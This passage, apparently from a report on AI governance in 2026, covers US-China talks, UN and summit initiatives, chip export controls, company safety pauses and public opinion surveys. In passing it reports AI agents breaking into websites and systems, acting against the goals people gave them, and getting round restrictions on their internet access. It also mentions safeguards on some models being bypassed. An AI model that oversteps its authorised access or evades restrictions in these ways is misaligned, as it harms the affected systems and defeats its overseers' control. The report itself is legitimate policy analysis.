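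The American and Chinese governments did not sign the call, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported at the launch. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, so the call covers some of the leading American AI companies without the US government's agreement. But those companies can withdraw whenever they like. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

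Macron has since argued that countries should require acceptance of the call's principles for access to their markets, dpa-AFX reports. This would create the kind of penalty that helped the Montreal Protocol. It would also start a trade dispute with the United States, which may be why it remains a proposal.

### Scientific advice at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists who assess the evidence on AI. It also created an annual Global Dialogue where governments can discuss AI. The panel's role is roughly that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It is not allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

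The panel released a preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) emphasise the report's evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Their organisation had proposed a panel of this kind, so they are not neutral, but their summary suggests how wide the panel's subject is. The break-in at Hugging Face happened a few days after the report came out, and the panel later judged it to be among the clearest warnings so far of a loss of control.

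A shared scientific account is most useful to countries that have no experts. It might also bring rivals' beliefs about the danger closer together, and in the race models, whether a state holds back can depend on those beliefs. But the scientists cannot enter a laboratory or demand documents. If a government tried to hide an accident, they could be as wrong about it as some outsiders were about Sverdlovsk.

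The Dialogue's main achievement so far is bringing more countries into talks about AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the countries represented in Geneva had never joined an international discussion of AI.

### Bridgetown

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told Goldberg that they held it because AI models had broken into websites and acted against the goals people had given them, and because 135 countries had raised AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 the year before and three in 2017.

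At the end of the meeting, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The organisers wanted common principles and methods that each country could adapt, and never intended to negotiate a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Berliner Zeitung adds that independent experts would examine advanced models and that countries would report serious incidents to one another. Guterres also hopes for about $3 billion to help poorer countries build their own expertise, but the hosts' closing statement named no donors.

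Gill said that this expertise is uneven. Rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six in total. Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs a switch to turn off the systems it buys. Barbados could demand the switch in its contracts without help from other countries, although it has little bargaining power. Making a laboratory pay would depend on courts or governments elsewhere, as does Australia's complaint against OpenAI.

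The agenda left out military AI. *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, a preview on the news aggregator Head Topics, expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had committed to anything. In September, 22 leaders had called for control of frontier models. Support for that call had since grown to 32 states and the European Commission, but still did not include the United States or China.

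### The American–Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, as reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side explained its view of the risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

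The United States and China took up AI again under President Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that he and Xi had agreed to an official dialogue on it (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first discussion took place in September as part of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

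Xi then came to Washington, and on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the results. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". They would hold the next exchange by November and also establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

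The Chinese foreign ministry called the same two results a dialogue and a channel on AI. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the ministry replied only that China "respects the US side's wording". This disagreement is harmless in itself, but it shows that one side's account of what the other accepted needs checking.

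The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Three days after the fact sheet, a Chinese spokesman called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump had told the General Assembly that week that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasts this remark with Xi's insistence on human control.

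Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. He had earlier mentioned two possible topics: agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to private groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

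These are sensible places to begin, since neither government wants a misunderstanding or wants terrorists to obtain a new germ. But nothing on Bessent's list would limit what either country builds.

### The incident channel

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the channel was announced, it was unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would tell the other. Public information about staff and thresholds consists mainly of suggestions from outside experts VOA interviewed.

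Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an agent that gets into computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would have met the first threshold but not the second. Officials could miss a real emergency among minor reports if the threshold is too low, and might not call until the damage is done if it is too high. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that deliberate attacks need different treatment from accidents, and that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

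Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps within the existing AI safety institutes. Before that, each government would have to make its companies report serious incidents, because it can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. If a company were as slow as OpenAI was over the Medicare breach, the American president might not know about an incident in time to warn Beijing.

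### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the state news agency, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account contains nothing about military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

On the American side, Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part "in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's account but do not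 confirm it.

Even going by Bessent's account alone, the pledge could cover every military decision or only major actions. A drone that picks out and destroys one truck is making a military decision, but few generals would call that a major action. A rule covering every decision would forbid weapons that both armies want, while a rule covering only major operations would forbid letting a machine start a war, which no government is known to want. A person could also be "involved" merely by approving whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure may do that unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed at the end of November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

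Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of "moderate regulations" that the United States and China would work on together, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He gave no details, and he ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks that both governments had announced for November. The two governments may count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as that round. The Korea Times understood the White House to mean that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

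### First steps, or only words?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that dialogue can still build confidence. The history of nuclear arms control partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and on a partial test ban that August. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any nuclear accident that might start a war. They agreed on the first limits to their arsenals a year later.

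The details make the comparison less encouraging. The hotline agreement was a signed document that specified the cables, the route and the equipment, and the line was working by the end of August. Limits on weapons took another nine years, and both arsenals grew enormously in that time. Governments may not have that long to agree limits on AI. A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his counterpart's call. And people remember the hotline partly because arms control followed. The Geneva talks of 2024 also looked like a first step, but no second round followed while Biden was president.

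Almost none of these agreements are legally binding, but that doesn't make them worthless. A public promise that no court could enforce can still help in an assurance game, though not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The incident channel is the most plausible real first step, because warning a rival about an accident usually helps both sides and requires neither to give up its lead. The summit declarations are the least plausible, because after three years signatories have promised to evaluate, share and discuss, but hardly any government has promised another not to build something. Better evidence of progress would be a published threshold for alerts, a law in both countries requiring companies to report, or a written version of the military pledge signed by both presidents.

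Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. They will have less time to discuss AI because they must also deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to put AI near the top of its agenda. The next Global Dialogue is planned for New York that year, and Guterres's deadline falls that November, eleven months after he leaves office.

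## How national competition has affected decisions about AI

Neither the United States nor China has promised to hold back a system it could build, and American officials usually give China as the reason. Their explanation is hard to assess, because a government can cite a dangerous rival to justify whatever it already wants to do. Decisions in which a government or a company gave something up are better evidence, and there were several in 2026.

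### The American case against slowing down

The day after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that the United States had to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI, wins". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. On 14 September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

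Trump sounded milder in November, after his party's losses in the midterm elections. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with the Democrats on them, as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also said that China had no guardrails. When his interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that it had those of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever Xi said was law in China (Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). Trump was wrong that China has no guardrails, since its regulators have required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023. But because those rules mostly restrict what a chatbot can say, they may not slow a Chinese laboratory much.

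Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Xi's call in Shenzhen for coordination and human control commits no Chinese laboratory to anything.

The US government has also given reasons other than competition for rejecting global control of AI. A year before Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, did the same at a UN meeting, citing national sovereignty and the faults of bureaucracy. An administration with these views might have turned down a global authority even if China had no AI industry.

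### China as a convenient argument

Trump had domestic reasons to dislike talk of a slowdown. Shares fell on the morning of 14 September because investors expected less data centre construction, and many voters already opposed the data centres and feared for their jobs (The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026)). He had also used competition with China to argue against state AI laws. In November 2025 he urged Congress to replace them with a single federal standard, warning that otherwise China would "easily catch us" (Sullivan's *Trump urges US Congress to block state AI rules* (2025)). Opponents of an earlier attempt had feared for child safety and copyright laws, and a child safety law in one state seems unlikely to decide a contest between great powers.

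Companies also appeal to national competition. When the Biden administration proposed worldwide limits on chip exports in January 2025, it said they would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries. Nvidia replied that the limits would squander America's technological advantage (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025)). Both sides claimed to be protecting the American lead, so we can't infer from that claim why either held its position, and Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose the limits.

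Trump's record on chips does not fit well with what he has said about the AI race. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. If he believed that the winner of the race would take everything, he might be expected to keep such chips for his own side. Defenders of the sale argued that it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so even this decision can be presented as a way of beating China.

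### Renting chips abroad

A stronger case is the rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Earlier controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China and about 40 other countries, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this requirement can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that somebody will pass the chips on.

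The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as roughly 15,800 units, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750, citing TechCrunch. At 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, but more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies do training that MIRI considers too dangerous for anyone, and hinders only much larger projects. It was evidently designed to keep a competitor behind. Reducing the danger from AI in general would require a lower limit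 that also applied to Americans.

Rivalry with China clearly mattered, since the rule costs American chipmakers sales and annoys friendly countries. Domestic politics probably affected the timing. Critics had accused the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of handling chip controls badly, and American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* also connects the rule with the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal involving Megaspeed. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of controls on sales to China.

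China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. The US Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Bessent, who headed the Treasury, was also leading the American side of the AI dialogue, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the rule or the dialogue represented American policy.

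Yet the damage to diplomacy was not obvious. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, predicted that the dispute would overshadow the Shenzhen meeting. Three days after the announcement, the presidents met warmly, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Perhaps export controls reduce trust less than critics fear. But a friendly meeting requires very little trust compared with an agreement to let inspectors into data centres, which nobody has yet tried.

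The export controls might make such an agreement easier to check. Exporters must now keep records of how a foreign data centre investigates its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors would want the same information, though at present it would help one side watch the other. The controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which American records do not cover.

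### Restrictions on friendly countries

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the order raised questions about the evidence for it and how anyone could review it.

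A safety problem triggered the order, so this isn't simply a case of competition. But a failed safeguard is as dangerous when an American criminal exploits it as when a foreign one does. Drawing the line by nationality makes sense only if the main worry is what other countries would do with the models. The order applied to allies as well as rivals.

Chatham House argues that countries without frontier developers are less willing to support strict AI rules because they depend on the United States or China for advanced AI and worry about losing access. Singapore has tried to keep its access while also supporting international rules. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and warned that strategic competition over technology had led countries to distrust one another. Seven weeks later Singapore was on the American list of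 places that need licences for chips.

### Companies under pressure

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the model it was building. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear example of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company's caution now depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

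Anthropic's closest competitors are American, however, so Congress could make them all pause under the same conditions without a treaty. The change is evidence about rivalry between companies, and only indirectly about rivalry between countries. Competition with China matters when somebody proposes such a law, because opponents can argue that the United States would fall behind.

Several companies have slowed down while their rivals carried on. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It began a broader pause in September after an agent got round the restrictions on its internet access, and its leaders described that pause as a competitive disadvantage. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably keep to what people had authorised it to do. Meta delayed a model over safety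 and security concerns, although Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole need not slow down. Anthropic followed with a six-week delay in November.

These cases show that a company can stop while its rivals keep going, but not that companies will accept a large sacrifice. The pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, and the companies were at or near the front of the field when they made them. They also had selfish reasons to be careful. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told Altman and Amodei to go ahead and slow down if their models were frightening enough, but to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, since a serious cyberattack could expose them to enormous claims for damages. If he is right, the threat of a lawsuit can already restrain companies partly as a regulator would, at least for harm that a court can trace to one company.

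On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and an oversight committee on its board. The accord gives the companies a common standard, but nobody can enforce it in court. It also sets no limit on how fast or how far they may develop AI, which is consistent with Trump's vow that day never to "stifle" the technology.

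### The size of the gap

The argument about falling behind depends on how close China is to the United States, and the measures disagree. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to match American ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, also combines tests, but reports the gap in points instead of months.

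| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| People's votes (Stanford) | January 2024 | 9.3% |
| People's votes (Stanford) | February 2025 | 1.7% |
| Time to catch up (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Combined tests (Artificial Analysis) | September 2026 | 58 points against 46 |

The 46 points belong to a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, which cited the score itself and claimed the lead among models that anyone can download. People may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one, so the votes probably understate the gap in difficult work. All these measures cover only models that outsiders can use. A government deciding whether to race would want to know about its rival's unreleased systems, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

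Agreement between two countries competing in AI is difficult whether the gap between them is small or large. With a small gap, both can hope to win, and a little cheating could change who leads. If the leader stood still under an agreement while the other country was seven months behind, and inspectors took eight months to detect cheating, the second country could secretly catch up before anyone noticed. With a large gap, the leader sees less reason to accept limits, and the country behind does not want to make its position permanent. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate the industry at home if it chooses. American politicians argue both that the country is too far ahead to need limits and that it is too close to losing to accept them.

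The second difficulty is easier to fix, at least in theory. A leader can offer a laggard something such as chips or access to models in return for accepting a limit, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled. A country that had just tightened its export controls would have plenty to offer, but it would have to explain to its voters why it was giving its main rival what it had just restricted.

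### Is China racing?

Much of Chinese policy suggests that China aims to put AI to use throughout its economy, whereas talk of "whoever wins" assumes that China and the United States have the same goal. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese developers also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which fits poorly with seeking a decisive advantage over the world. Lower spending also suggests a different aim. Chatham House cites a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025, while four American companies alone spent over $400 billion on capital projects that year, though not all of that was for AI.

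Some Chinese companies want to build the most powerful AI systems. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal and complained in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI would be only a beginning and the eventual goal was superintelligence. Chinese companies' demand for rented chips, which the November rule tries to block, shows that they want more computing power than they can get at home.

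Neither kind of evidence settles what the government intends. A country short of chips might emphasise everyday uses because it lacks the computing power for more, and change course when it has more chips. A secret military project would not appear in published plans. But companies that rent chips may need them mainly to serve customers, and a chief executive who talks about superintelligence may be addressing investors. The public evidence is more consistent with a government that gives priority to wide use, while letting its companies pursue the most advanced AI, than with a state-led race to superintelligence.

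In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics complained that the commission offered hardly any evidence that China had such a programme. The United States overestimated the Soviet Union in the missile race of the 1950s. If it is now overestimating China, its own hurry could persuade Chinese leaders to start racing too.

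### Secrecy and industry

Better information could correct such a mistake, but competition makes information harder to get. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential models and training methods. This objection hardly applies to the models that Chinese companies give away, so an agreement could begin with those. It does apply to how those models were trained, and to unreleased and military systems, which another government would most like to see. American companies also want to keep their methods secret, and a developer that reveals a weakness in its model may help attackers exploit it.

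Competition between allies also affects decisions about AI. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the European Union's planned requirements for the most general models. Technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Even a government with no wish to dominate others has a reason to listen to its own companies if it hopes they will catch up with America's.

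Chatham House concludes that cooperation on AI is close to impossible and that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis. This seems too pessimistic about small steps, since the United States and China have agreed to talk and to set up an incident channel while competing hard. But it may be right about binding limits. The 2026 break-ins led to statements and pauses, but the break-ins were mild enough that each government still treated its rival as the greater danger.

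### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Many people who worry about AI still want the United States to stay well ahead. They argue that a developer can stop to fix a dangerous system only if its rivals are far behind. A careful country with a long lead can then use that time for testing when the danger is greatest. Amodei's wish to slow down while keeping chips from China depends on this argument.

The way companies behave gives some support to the idea that a leader can use its lead to slow down. Since February, Anthropic's policy has made a pause depend on having a significant lead, and its delay in November was about a fifth as long as the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. A lead might also last longer than the current gap in months. If half of the laggard's progress comes from copying the leader, the laggard's speed eventually falls by half when the leader stops,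 and a seven-month lead lasts for 14 months.

Copying makes a lead in AI hard to build. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using thousands of false accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. If companies that are behind can learn this way, an expensive new model gives its maker a lead only until rivals have collected enough of its answers. A company could keep the model to itself, but then it would earn nothing from customers, and outsiders would know even less about what it had built.

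A more awkward problem is that each American company decides for itself whether to pause, even though the lead is national. On 7 September Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in Artificial Analysis's ratings. By the end of the month a new Anthropic model was five points higher. Neither company can use a seven-month national lead to pause if the other would overtake it in a few weeks. To use the lead for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together, which would take a law or an agreement much stronger than the White House accord.

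Critics such as Katzke and Futerman add that trying to widen a lead can provoke the rival to hurry, or to attack before it is too late. Supporters can answer that a world with no leader would be worse, because then nobody could safely stop. That reply is fair if the leader would stop, but so far the American government has cited its lead as a reason to keep going. Trump told CBS that the country was "leading number one" while explaining why he did not want much regulation (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*).

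## Surveys of public and expert opinion on global control

The American government has rejected global control of AI, and the Chinese government has offered no limits of its own, but their citizens may want something different. Surveys record what people say when asked, but it is much harder to find out what they would accept if a treaty closed a local data centre or let a rival catch up.

### Who wants a world government?

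Writers on both sides of the debate about world government have assumed that hardly anybody wants one. Ghassim and Pauli tested this assumption in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024) by surveying about 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together contain 54% of the world's population. Universities and academic research projects funded the work. Polling companies ran the main surveys online between 2018 and 2021, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and region.

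Each person read one randomly chosen description of a world government and said whether they supported it. One group read only the phrase "world government". Another read that people worldwide would take part through elections or in other ways. A third read that the world government would have "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read about both features. In 2021, some groups read about the coronavirus pandemic instead of the other global issues.

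| Kind of world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, counting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and focused on the pandemic (2021 only) | 72% | 74% |

Without any description, majorities in 11 of the 17 countries opposed the idea. Adding a single sentence about democracy raised support by 19 points. With both features, 75% to 82% supported it in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary. About 71% supported it in China, though only 6% did so strongly.

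Support was lowest in the United States, the only country where most people opposed every version. There, 70% rejected the bare phrase and 55% rejected the version with both features. The second figure is uncertain because nearly a third of the 1,063 Americans skipped the question, leaving roughly 180 answers for each version and a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ghassim and Pauli also cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" with the power to make binding decisions on global problems. A world government would do much the same thing, so some Americans may be objecting to the name.

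People in powerful, rich and free countries tended to be less enthusiastic about global control, perhaps because they had more to lose. The same countries are often powerful, rich and free, so it is hard to separate these influences with data from only 17 countries. Whatever its cause, the pattern is a difficulty for global control of AI, because a global authority would need the participation of the United States more than that of any other country.

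The descriptions were also favorable. They named goals that most people share and said that other matters would be left to national governments. They did not mention taxes, inspectors, AI, or what would happen when the rest of the world outvoted the respondent's country. Ghassim, in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, asked around 42,000 people in 17 countries about current global governance, and most did not consider it highly undemocratic. Many of those who approved of a democratic world government may therefore have liked the idea without feeling a need for it.

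### International rules for AI

A survey that makes people choose between proposals is more demanding than one that asks whether they like a single proposal. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 to survey 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

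People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They chose international rules over national ones by only about three points, roughly 51.5% to 48.5%. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in war, where one country's decisions most obviously affect another. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so the preference for international rules came from the other five countries.

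This is consistent with the 71% of Chinese respondents who liked a democratic world government in 2019. Someone can approve of international control in general and still prefer their own government's rules when they have to choose. The term "international level" is also vague enough to cover both a technical standard and the power to shut down a laboratory.

Americans seem willing to cooperate with allies. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Among both Democrats and Republicans, controls on AI exports to adversaries had more support than coordination with allies. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults and found majority support in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select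 and attack targets without a human decision.

Fear of AI does not always make people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Those who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the study's hypothesis. Perhaps they wanted their own side to have it, as in a security dilemma.

### Bans and pauses

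In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

Polls about an outright ban give very different answers depending on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, asked about a ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. It offered voters two different choices:

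| Choice | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Almost two thirds of voters chose a ban in the first row but only a fifth did in the second, so a campaigner and a company could each cite the figure that suits them. Most voters evidently wanted some control and chose the ban when nothing milder was available. The same survey found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This may overstate support for what sounds close to a ban on superintelligence, because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a reasonable-sounding statement, and people tend to agree with those.

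The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, reported that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*, a computer-written summary, gives the sample as 2,000. Respondents wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists to have more say over development than the companies. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that only 30% of the American public thought superhuman AI should never be developed.

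Pollsters have paid less attention to a global ban. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) presented respondents with a statement very close to the MIRI draft, supporting "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. But its analysis averaged the answers with those to two other statements, one about sentient robots, so the score cannot show how many people wanted the data centre ban.

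### If China does not slow down

A few days after Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that respondents generally wanted to slow it down. Yet most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Americans could have both only if China slowed down too, and these answers don't show which goal they would give up if it refused.

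The Associated Press poll suggests that keeping AI under human control matters more to respondents than competing with China. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

An older poll came closer to offering a real choice. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans how the United States should use its lead in AI. Half wanted it to enforce safety restrictions and tests to stop any country from building powerful AI, and 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China (TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*). The first option assumes that the United States could enforce restrictions on China, which is the main uncertainty.

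In the same poll, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first. The question described carefulness as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This made caution sound like national defence, so a voter could choose it without being willing to fall behind anyone.

### Surveys in China

Public surveys on AI risk are rare in China. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two leading universities. Of these students, 35% favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. In American polls the year before, 51% to 61% supported a pause. Another Chinese poll, by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, found that 27% favoured pausing the training of models more powerful than GPT-4.

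About 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85% wanted their own government to regulate AI. But 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and the students as a group ranked it last among the listed possible causes of human extinction.

Corvino and Li warn that these students do not represent China as a whole, and that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think are expected. The answers were anonymous, but to be paid, respondents had to give their ID on WeChat, China's main messaging service. Support for regulation and cooperation also matched the government's position.

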